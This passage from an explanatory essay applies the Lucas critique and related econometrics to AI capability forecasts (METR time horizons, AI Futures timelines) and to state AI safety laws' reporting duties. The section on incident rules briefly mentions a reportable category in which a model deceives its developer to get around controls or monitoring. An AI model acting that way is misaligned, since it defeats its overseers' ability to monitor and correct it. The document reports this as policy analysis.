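With a and b both equal to 0.5, the coefficient on money is 0.91 when μ is 0.9 and 0.71 when μ is 0.6. A forecaster who used the old coefficient after the rule changed would make the error Lucas described.

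Now suppose that a is 2, so that a × μ is greater than 1 under both rules. There are then many solutions. Rearranging the first equation gives the price that people expect next period:

E[p(t+1)] = 0.5 × p(t) − 0.25 × m(t)

The policy rule does not appear in this equation. People can predict the next price from the current price and money supply without knowing μ, and a regression of the next price on those two variables gives the same coefficients under both rules.

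This explanation requires unusual conditions. In Farmer's example of a single market, either the supply curve has to slope down or the demand curve has to slope up. People must also somehow settle on one of the many possible paths. Farmer proposed that they keep revising their forecasts by a fixed rule, and he worked out when such a rule would be rational.

His account also requires indeterminacy, meaning that the economy has many possible paths, both before and after the policy change. In Lubik and Surico's account, the break occurs because the new rule moves the economy from many paths to one. Whether the old coefficients survive can therefore depend on whether the new rule ends the indeterminacy.

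### Hendry's account: unexpected shifts in averages

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, doubted that the Lucas critique explains why economic forecasts sometimes fail badly. He argued that the main cause is a large, unexpected shift in the average level or growth rate of a series. A war or a financial innovation can produce such a shift even when no policy rule has changed.

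An invented example shows why averages matter so much. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent, and half of any departure from that average remains a year later:

forecast for next year = 2 + 0.5 × (this year's inflation − 2)

Suppose the share of inflation's deviation from its average that remains a year later rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while the average stays at 2 percent. If inflation is 4 percent this year, a forecaster still using 0.5 predicts 3 percent for next year, which is below the typical outcome of 3.6 percent. If inflation is 0 percent, the forecast is 1 percent, which is above the typical outcome of 0.4 percent. These errors cancel over time, and the forecaster may never notice the change.

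If the average rises to 6 percent instead, the errors don't cancel. Starting from 2 percent, inflation typically goes to 4 percent the next year, 5 percent the year after and then 5.5 percent. The forecasts for those years are 2, 3 and 3.5 percent. Each forecast is 2 points too low, and the errors continue until the forecaster changes the equation.

A cruder rule recovers much faster. Someone who always expects next year's inflation to equal this year's is wrong by 2 points in the first year, 1 in the second and half a point in the third. Hendry noted that simple, adaptive rules often do well in forecasting competitions. He cited a comparison by Norwegian researchers in which the Norwegian central bank's model gave the best forecasts over a single stretch of twelve quarters. When the researchers split the same period into three years and made a new forecast for each, a rule that projected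 the latest growth rate did best most often.

Hendry thought that sensible people would use such forecasting rules themselves, because nobody can foresee unexpected shifts. They would keep forecasting in the same way after a new policy took effect, even as their forecasts changed, so old relationships could survive a change of policy rule. His argument is less convincing when a government announces a simple and credible change, since people who ignored the news would be making an avoidable mistake.

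He also showed that a serious change can easily go undetected. He simulated a two-variable economy for 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the signs of three of its four main coefficients without changing the variables' averages. A standard test found the break in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 simulations, even when applied at the correct date. Yet most of the estimated effects of a shock had changed sign, so an adviser who relied on the old equations could have recommended the opposite of the right policy.

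Lucas had argued that a model can forecast well and still be unfit for judging policy. Hendry added that poor forecasts don't rule a model out either. If a war raises average inflation, for example, a model's forecasts may be wrong for years while its estimate of what a rise in interest rates would do remains accurate.

Hendry's account overlaps with Lucas's, because a new policy rule can itself shift an average. A central bank that adopts a lower inflation target, for example, is trying to lower average inflation. Rudebusch called the resulting change in an equation's constant term an obvious effect of the Lucas critique, although he left it out of his simulations. A new policy rule may also have caused the shifts in average levels in Estrella and Fuhrer's forward-looking model.

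### Why the old equations looked stable

The apparent stability of the old equations could mean that the policy regimes were close together, that people were slow to respond to new regimes, or that the tests were too weak to find breaks. The evidence that the regimes were close is fairly good if we compare the consequences of their rules. Taylor's estimates of the Fed's rule before 1980 and after 1987 differ by far more than their margins of error, but in Rudebusch's simulations, even rules this different lead people to behave in similar ways. Leeper and Zha found much the same with their two close regimes.

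Slow learning is harder to judge. In Farmer's version, people use rules of thumb after a change of regime and revise them as they see more data. The relationships would then shift over several years, and a test for a sudden break in 1979 might miss the change. Estrella and Fuhrer's backward-looking model passed the test for 1979 but failed it for 1983, when the public had seen several years of the new policy, which would fit this explanation. But a single date is weak evidence, because the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and another change in the Fed's procedures. Slow learning also isn't needed to explain stability, since Rudebusch's simulations produced it even though the people in them understood each new rule at once.

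The tests are weak. Lindé, Hendry, and Lubik and Surico each simulated a change in an economy and found that standard tests often missed it. Rudebusch replied that the tests could not be powerless, because similar ones had found breaks in the Fed's own rule and in several forward-looking models. That is true, but tests find some breaks much more easily than others. The strongest rejection in Estrella and Fuhrer's results came from a shift in averages, the kind of break Hendry expected tests to catch. Tests that catch such shifts can still miss a change in how strongly people respond to policy.

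These doubts matter less for choices like those of 1990 and 1994, which stay within a regime. The evidence gives a central bank adviser no strong reason to abandon a VAR when considering four months of somewhat higher or lower interest rates. It is less reassuring about a change on the scale of 1979, where researchers still disagree about whether the old coefficients remained stable. It is even less informative about rules that no central bank has tried. Rudebusch warned that equations that remained stable through past changes of rule may still be unsuitable for judging a rule outside historical experience.

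## What forecasts from AI trends assume about policy

AI forecasters have a much shorter record than economists who study the Fed, and they have no equation for policy. Many make a trend forecast, which extends a measured series at its past rate of growth, and add a sentence about what governments and companies will do.

### The series that forecasters extend

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times human experts on a set of tasks and then has models attempt each task about eight times. It fits a curve that predicts a model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time, then finds the task length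 at which the predicted rate is 50 percent. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also gives an 80 percent horizon.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR's latest evidence on public models is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. For example, models designed new AI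 evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a forecaster uses such a series. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. At the long-run rate, it would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

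The calculation behind a forecast of this type is

horizon = 5 hours × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The formula, which has no term for policy, gives 18 hours after 13 months if the doubling time is seven months and 48 hours if it is four months.

Other series combine many benchmark results into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI company Anthropic keeps its own index. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic's own index showed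 a speed-up of 1.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A third approach extends the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire its human software engineers instead. In their simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI now makes coding 2 times as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the wait is

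5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would move to early 2030.

### Where policy enters

Investors and developers base how much they invest partly on the rules they expect. That money pays for computing power and researchers to develop more capable models, which testers then measure. A trend in calendar time predicts those measurements from the date alone.

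An invented example shows what this leaves out. Let s be the number of times that spending on AI development doubles in a year, and e the number of times that the time horizon doubles for each doubling of spending. The horizon then doubles

g = e × s

times a year. If s = 2 and e = 1, the horizon doubles twice a year. A forecaster who fits a line through past horizons learns that g is 2, but not which part of it depends on policy. The investment forecaster in the first section was in the same position, with a coefficient of 1.8 that was really b × r.

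A trend forecast assumes that governments will keep taking similar actions at a similar rate to those in the sample years. Legislators passed some laws and debated others during those years, and the data already include whatever effect this had. Assuming that this process continues is different from assuming no new rules, just as keeping the Fed's usual rule was different from holding the interest rate at 8.20 percent. The assumption also depends on the sample, because a trend line that starts in 2019 averages over a different mix of investment and policy from one that starts in 2024.

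The relationship between inputs and capability can also change while policy stays the same. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered this figure very uncertain. In the example, e has risen because researchers have better tools. This is closer to Hendry's unexpected shift in a growth rate than to the Lucas critique, so a break in the trend is not in itself evidence that policy caused it.

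### Three ways a policy can defeat the forecast

The table continues the example for one year. The "calendar forecast" assumes that the horizon always doubles twice a year. The "spending forecast" uses actual spending but assumes that e is still 1.

| Event | s | e | Actual change in horizon | Calendar forecast | Spending forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past process continues | 2 | 1 | × 4 | × 4 | × 4 |
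| Permit delays slow the building of data centres | 1 | 1 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Developers expect a licensing law | 1 | 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Spending falls by half | −1 | unknown | unknown | × 4 | × 0.5 |

Permit delays reduce an input to AI development without changing how that input relates to capability. A forecast that extrapolates capability by date will be too high, but a forecaster who tracks spending can correct it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this type of adjustment in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, although not because of any policy. They expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly, so they forecast slower progress, not counting AI's help with research.

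The licensing law is a true case of the Lucas critique. Suppose a legislature announces that, in two years, companies will need a licence to sell their most capable systems. Nobody has to stop anything yet, but investors who expect a smaller market provide less money, and developers move researchers to cheaper, narrower products, so each doubling of spending adds less to the horizon. Both s and e fall, so even the spending forecast is too high. The forecasts could instead be too low, because developers might hurry to sell their systems before the law takes effect, much as firms buy equipment early when they expect a tax credit to expire. Data from years when nobody expected licensing can't show which response would be stronger.

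A 50% fall in spending is outside the range of the data. The spending forecast then wrongly implies that the horizon will halve, even though existing models don't become less capable when investment falls. Progress might slow, stop or continue through cheaper methods. A forecaster who has only seen spending rise has no estimate of e for a year when it falls, even if everyone's expectations about policy stay the same.

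One policy can cause all three failures. A strict licensing law might reduce spending, change what developers work on and push both outside their past range. Tracking inputs would then correct only part of the error.

### Five questions to ask about a policy

Leeper and Zha's modesty statistic requires an estimated series of policy shocks, and no such series exists for AI policy. Policy actions on AI include laws, executive orders and company promises, which have no common unit of measurement, and nobody has estimated a rule that predicts them. The outcome series are also short. For example, when METR (2026) moved its time horizons to a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 models.

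Dividing a policy's expected effect by the usual scatter of models around the trend would not give a modesty statistic, because that scatter comes from research breakthroughs, the timing of releases and measurement error as well as from policy.

A forecaster can still ask what the statistic is meant to show. The following five questions were written for this reference, based on the work of Sims and of Leeper and Zha. Nobody has tested them on AI data, and they lead to a judgment rather than a number.

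1. Is there precedent for the policy in the sample?
2. How long will the measure last?
3. Would it change what developers and investors expect of later policy?
4. How firmly do they hold their present expectations?
5. Does the forecast series depend on the behaviour that the policy affects?

Whether a policy has precedent depends on its type, as with Sims's peanut tax. If agencies have often delayed permits for data centres, the trend already includes the effect of such delays, and people expect more of them even if the date of the next one surprises them. A licensing law has no such precedent, even if the government announces it long in advance.

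Duration matters because a run of ordinary actions can become extraordinary, as in Sims's example of twelve small rises. AI series also grow so fast that a long measure sets them back far more than a short one. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, a three-month stop leaves it about 40 percent below trend. Cotra's confidence interval for a single model was much wider than that gap, so the effect might be hard to see. After two years without growth, the horizon would be one sixty-fourth of its trend value. If AI tools speed up the development of later models, as METR's estimate suggests, delaying one model could also slow its successors.

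Whether a policy changes expectations depends on what people think it means for later policy, as with the subsidy cut. A small fee on large training runs might alarm investors if they expect a ban to follow, while a costly emergency measure might hardly affect their plans if they believe it will end on time. But if investors would fund the same data centres under the old or new rules, it matters little which rules they expect.

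The question about firmness comes from Leeper and Zha's case E, where the public began with the wrong beliefs. Expectations about AI policy were probably not firm in late 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes requirements for independent audits that were slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Outside evaluators' access to AI companies still depended on company policy. If investors already take several regimes seriously, they can conclude from a minor decision that one of them has arrived. A trend fitted to calmer years may have been wrong even before the decision, because investors had already begun to prepare for it.

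The answer to the last question can make the others matter much less. METR's tracker covers public models. If a new rule delays model releases by six months but does not slow research, the tracker will show a six-month gap while capability inside the companies keeps rising. The difference between public and unreleased models already affects estimates. Infobae reports that Anthropic's technical card for a model called Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

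A policy can also affect the use of AI without affecting benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google and says that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a rule about how companies use AI at work might leave the benchmark trend unchanged but still make a forecast of what AI does for those companies wrong. A forecaster should therefore ask the five questions about the outcome that matters as well as the series that is easiest to extend.

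A trend forecast remains usable after a two-month permit delay, perhaps with a small correction for lost time, if such delays are common and nobody reads this one as a sign of stricter policy. If officials instead present the delay as the start of a permanent limit on data centres, earlier delays no longer help the forecaster much, because they came with no such message. The forecaster then needs a separate forecast for each policy regime that people might expect.

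### When progress itself provokes policy

Policy may also respond to the trend. As AI improves, officials and voters have more to worry about, so governments might tighten the rules. Early events offer some support for this. In 2023, when AI still had little effect on the economy, the US president issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain hosted an international summit. If governments acted that early, they might do much more once the effects are large and people fear losing control of the technology.

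It is less clear whether governments will do so without pressure. People already worried about AI had campaigned hard for some of those measures, so these don't show how governments behave when nobody campaigns. But China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and the European Union drafted its AI Act before fears of an AI catastrophe were widespread. Some demand for regulation evidently did not depend on those fears.

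Regulation can also come too late or miss its target. Tobacco and asbestos companies held off strict rules for decades. If AI progress accelerates sharply, legislators may still be debating when the most important developments occur. Strict rules on automating jobs could delay AI's spread through the economy without slowing work on the most capable models. So a forecaster might expect a strong political response and still barely change a forecast of time horizons.

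If governments do respond to capability, a trend forecast can fail even if their policy rule stays the same. Suppose a government has always intended to slow development once the time horizon reaches 40 hours. The horizon is now 10 hours and doubles every six months, so it reaches 40 hours after one year. Extrapolating the trend gives 160 hours after two years. But the government acts at 40 hours, so the horizon doubles only once in the second year and reaches 80 hours. The data behind the forecast didn't include the government's response because the horizon had never been high enough to trigger it.

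In this example, investors who knew the government's intentions would have planned for them from the start, so their behaviour in the data would already reflect the rule. Investors who learned of the rule only when the government acted might change their plans abruptly. A forecaster who looks only at the forecast horizon can't tell these situations apart in advance, because the government does nothing before the threshold in either case.

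Forecasts can influence the policies they make assumptions about. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The same post called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. If companies and governments follow that advice, the milestone will probably arrive later than forecast. The delay would not show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

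### Stating the condition and weighting the regimes

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional, and the wording of their conditions matters. The August forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". A company that held back a model for a few weeks to test it would violate that condition, but probably not the condition in the November post.

Both conditions differ from a continuation of past policy. If companies or regulators caused some delays during the sample years, those delays slowed the measured trend. Extending the trend would then give a later date than development at the fastest feasible pace would. The difference may be small, but a forecaster who estimates growth under one condition and publishes a forecast for another should adjust for it.

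A forecast that assumes no slowdown helps someone decide whether to impose one, but a school or a pension fund has to plan for what will actually happen, including the possibility that somebody slows AI down. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50 percent likely. He allowed for a slowdown in words, adding that his timelines would lengthen if AI companies or governments limited the pace of development.

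To put a number on this allowance, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a milestone under each regime and weight it by the chance of that regime. In this invented example, the milestone is some level of AI capability by the end of 2028. Underlying technical progress is equally likely to be fast or slow:

| Technical progress | Chance that governments impose a slowdown | Chance of the milestone without a slowdown | Chance of the milestone with a slowdown |
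|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% | 5% |

If governments were certain not to intervene, the chance of the milestone would be 50 percent, the average of 80 and 20. With a certain slowdown, it would be 17.5 percent. The overall chance of a slowdown is 40 percent, so simple weighting gives

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 17.5 = 37 percent

This is too high, because it treats a slowdown as equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. In the table, governments intervene mostly when progress is fast, which is when intervention prevents the most. The correct calculation weights the regimes separately for each pace of progress:

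Fast: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent

Slow: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percent

The average is 33.5 percent. A forecaster who publishes only the 50 percent figure may be right about the technology and still mislead readers who overlook the condition.

Forecasters should weight probabilities in this way rather than average the dates. The milestone might never arrive under a permanent ban, so there would be no date to average. Even without a ban, a few very late outcomes can dominate the mean. In the August forecasts, Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

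The weights on the policy regimes are guesses about politics, and the AI record provides little evidence for setting them. It is therefore better to publish the forecast for each regime along with the weights, so that readers who think a slowdown is more likely can change the weights and keep the technical estimates.

### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

If a slowdown does happen, nobody will observe what AI would have achieved without one. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, deal with the same problem in epidemiology, where a modeller may predict hospital admissions for high and low vaccination rates and then see a rate in between. They divide the gap between projection and outcome into two parts:

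projection − outcome = (projection − what would have happened under the assumed condition) + (what would have happened under the assumed condition − outcome)

The first bracket is the model's own error. The second arises because the world did not follow the assumed scenario.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will reach a time horizon of 40 hours if nobody slows development. Governments do slow it, and the horizon reaches only 20 hours. If good evidence later suggests that it would have reached 50 hours without the slowdown, then the forecast was 10 hours too low and the slowdown reduced the horizon by 30 hours. Adjusting the model downwards because its forecast was 20 hours above the actual result would make it worse.

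The hard part is estimating the 50 hours. Howerton and Lessler suggest using natural variation. If vaccination rates differ among US states, for instance, a researcher can estimate how admissions depend on them, and then how many admissions a state would have had at a different rate. Frontier AI has no equivalent of fifty separate states. Researchers could compare companies that faced different rules, but those companies compete for the same chips and staff and learn from one another's products, so a slowdown at one affects the rest.

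Another approach is to score only the forecasts whose conditions were nearly met. Howerton and Lessler recommend this only when better methods aren't available, partly because the qualifying cases may not be representative. In the example with fast and slow progress, if governments usually intervene when progress is fast, progress will have been slow in most of the cases where they don't intervene. The milestone occurs in 40 percent of those cases, but its chance would be 50 percent if governments were certain not to intervene. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who had predicted 50 percent would therefore appear too optimistic about the technology.

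The forecaster can also rerun the original model with the policy that actually occurred and compare the result with the outcome. This is a useful test of whether the model handles a slowdown correctly, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would have been without one. The forecaster also has to ignore everything learned since the original forecast. That would be difficult for AI Futures, whose members began looking for changes to their model soon after METR's report. Their most aggressive August forecast had given a probability below 4 percent to the acceleration they inferred from the report in November.

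Howerton and Lessler propose that modellers publish in advance a simpler version of their model that gives a projection for any value of the scenario. An AI forecaster could publish a table of expected time horizons for slowdowns of different lengths and strengths. If one of these slowdowns occurred, others could look up the matching forecast without relying on the forecaster's memory. The table would still have to include a guess about how investors and developers would respond, and the trend provides no evidence about that.

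## Reporting duties, audits and incident rules

Most laws that apply to leading AI developers at the end of 2026 require them to publish safety plans, file summaries and report accidents, but let them keep training models. These laws give investors little reason to change their plans, so trends in computing power and capability should continue. The trend in reported AI accidents may shift, however, because the laws change who has to report them.

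### What the laws require

California's SB 53 came first. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. "Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

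New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026) repeats most of California's definitions and duties but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same deadline and adds an annual audit by an independent third party.

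| Law | Duties begin | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

In November, New York was already preparing to enforce its law. It opened a registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and a week later the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

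The European Union's AI Act requires more. Providers of general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, two hundred times New York's highest penalty.

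The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and carries no penalties. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

### Why compute and capability trends should survive

Judged by the five questions in the previous section, these rules look modest for training compute and time horizons. They have plenty of precedent. California's legislators found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all reported consistently. Developers can also meet the transparency duty with the "system card" they often publish with a new model. New York's law adds even less, since its main duties have applied to the same companies in California for a year.

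The costs are probably small too. The best-known estimates are for a different part of the EU's Act, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,000 euros a year to maintain. Frontier developers have more to do and employ more expensive people. But even if they spent ten times the upper estimate, the first-year cost would be about 4 million euros, or 4 percent of a training run costing 100 million. If all of that came out of the training budget, and spending doubled every six months as in the earlier example, the company would reach any given level of spending about eleven days late.

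None of the American laws forbids a training run because of its size or risks. New York bars a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's statement mainly lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share. A company can meet this registration requirement without changing anything about the model.

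A developer's own framework could be a bigger obstacle. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its framework, so a voluntary promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes a legal duty. The developer can still rewrite the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Some companies will therefore probably write vaguer frameworks, which would considerably affect counts of safety commitments but have very little effect on compute forecasts.

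The state laws also impose no waiting period before a release, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the same day as the model. A federal order from June 2026 comes closer to imposing one. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order requests a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. If every release came a month later, and time horizons were doubling every four months, the horizon of the best public model would be about 16 percent below trend. The delay would shift the trend once without changing its slope, unless developers also slowed their research. The actual effect is probably smaller, because officials can examine a model while the developer is still testing it.

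### Developers close to a threshold

A company that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations can avoid the American duties for that model by making the run about a tenth smaller. If its largest run normally grows fourfold a year, this sets it back by less than a month. A company that plans 3 × 10^26 would have to cut its run by two-thirds, losing more than nine months of growth, to avoid some paperwork. Only developers just above the 10^26 threshold have much reason to adjust, and the largest runs of companies at the frontier soon grow well past it.

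There seems to be no well-documented case so far of a developer shrinking a run for this reason, but firms do respond to thresholds elsewhere. In France, several labour regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later argued that many of these firms were under-reporting their staff rather than staying small.

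AI developers could do something similar with compute. The American laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a run into stages. But their definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs then help to train a smaller one. If developers used this method more, the recorded compute of released models could bunch just below 10^26 while total compute stayed on trend. The laws could therefore distort a forecast of how many models exceed 10^26 much more than a forecast of total compute.

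California's definition of a "frontier model" may also change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend updates. Anyone who counts frontier models should record the compute of each one, so that a change in the definition isn't mistaken for a change in the industry.

The revenue threshold is harder to exploit, since few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York originally defined large developers by compute, then switched to California's revenue test. Under this test, a laboratory with billions in investment but almost no sales could train the largest model in the world and still face only the lighter duties.

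### When reports rise and accidents don't

Data breach reports in Britain are a clear example of how a reporting duty changes a count. On 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to require organisations to report most breaches of personal data within 72 hours, the deadline New York has now chosen for AI incidents. Before then, most British organisations had no legal duty to report. The Information Commissioner's Office, the national regulator, received about 3,300 reports in the year from April 2017, and about 14,000 from 25 May 2018 to the start of May 2019.

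Many British organisations were evidently reporting minor data breaches to be safe, so the fourfold rise in reports in a year did not mean that data security had become four times worse. The regulator closed more than 12,000 of the new cases, and only about 17.5 percent of them required the organisation to take any action. A forecaster who assumed the same growth rate would have predicted about 59,000 reports for the following year.

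The number of AI reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share that developers notice × share of those that they report

In an invented example, 40 incidents occur in a year. Developers notice 20 of them and disclose 10. The next year, a law makes developers improve their monitoring and report everything they find. That year 30 incidents occur, and developers notice and report 27 of them. Reports nearly triple even though incidents fall by a quarter.

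The American laws could also keep the official count very low, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but this means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers and did $10 million of damage, the incident would not qualify on that ground. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

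The remaining category covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It requires no injury or damage, and it will probably produce many of the reports. It also depends more than the other categories on how closely developers look and how they judge what they find. New York's reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer with weaker monitoring therefore has less to report, even if its models are no safer.

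Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. A company's reports could therefore jump in the year after its revenue passes $500 million simply because it can now be fined for not reporting.

A forecaster who adds up the states' official figures can also count the same incident three times. The individual reports are exempt from public records laws, but each state will publish anonymised annual totals. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If there were 12 incidents a year and developers reported each one in every state with a duty in force, the combined total could be 12 in 2027, 24 in 2028 and 36 in 2029. Outsiders would have trouble spotting the duplicates because the totals are anonymised. Members of the public can also file reports, and the agencies may choose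 whether to review them, so the totals will depend partly on how busy the agencies are.

The law changes which incidents forecasters see, so the incident count can become misleading even if developers don't expect a new policy or change how they build models. This differs from the problem Lucas described, in which people change their behavior in response to policy.

### What a light law implies about the next one

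Investors might care less about today's duties than about the future rules they infer from them. New York's law gives them some reason to, because the office that enforces it can add reporting and publication requirements without a new vote in the legislature and must recommend updates to the law in its annual reports. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Later legislators could also attach stricter conditions to a filing requirement that already covers development.

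Each of the three state laws has also been stricter than the last in at least one respect. New York shortened California's deadline and raised the penalty for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits. As with Sims's twelve small rises, the series may be more unusual than any one of the laws. Companies can't easily avoid these laws by moving, because their models operate in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the states have in effect created a national standard.

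But anyone who followed these bills from the start also saw them get weaker. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took the risk assessments for internal models out of public view. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. The federal order's 90 days became a month. An investor could reasonably conclude that strict proposals tend to be much weaker by the time they take effect.

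To estimate roughly how much the signal could matter, suppose investors see a 20 percent chance of strict licensing within five years, and a new reporting law is 1.2 times as likely if licensing is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the law raises their estimate to about 23 percent. If licensing would cut investment by 30 percent, and investors adjust in proportion to its probability, they invest about 1 percent less today. Four such laws would raise the estimate to 34 percent and lower investment by about 4 percent.

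That second figure is probably too high, because it rests on treating the laws as independent evidence. Illinois and New York copied much of California's text, so the later laws are weaker evidence of where policy is heading than the first. The kill-switch remark could matter more than any of these laws if investors took it seriously, since it concerns a different type of rule. To find out whether they did, a forecaster could compare the funding or share prices of exposed companies with those of similar companies just before and after such an announcement.

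### The view that even light rules slow development

Some investors and industry groups argue that these laws do real damage. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has argued that a patchwork of state rules burdens start-ups in particular, since they have fewer lawyers. Besides costing money, compliance takes time away from development, because the people who know enough to write a risk assessment are often those who would otherwise be working on the model.

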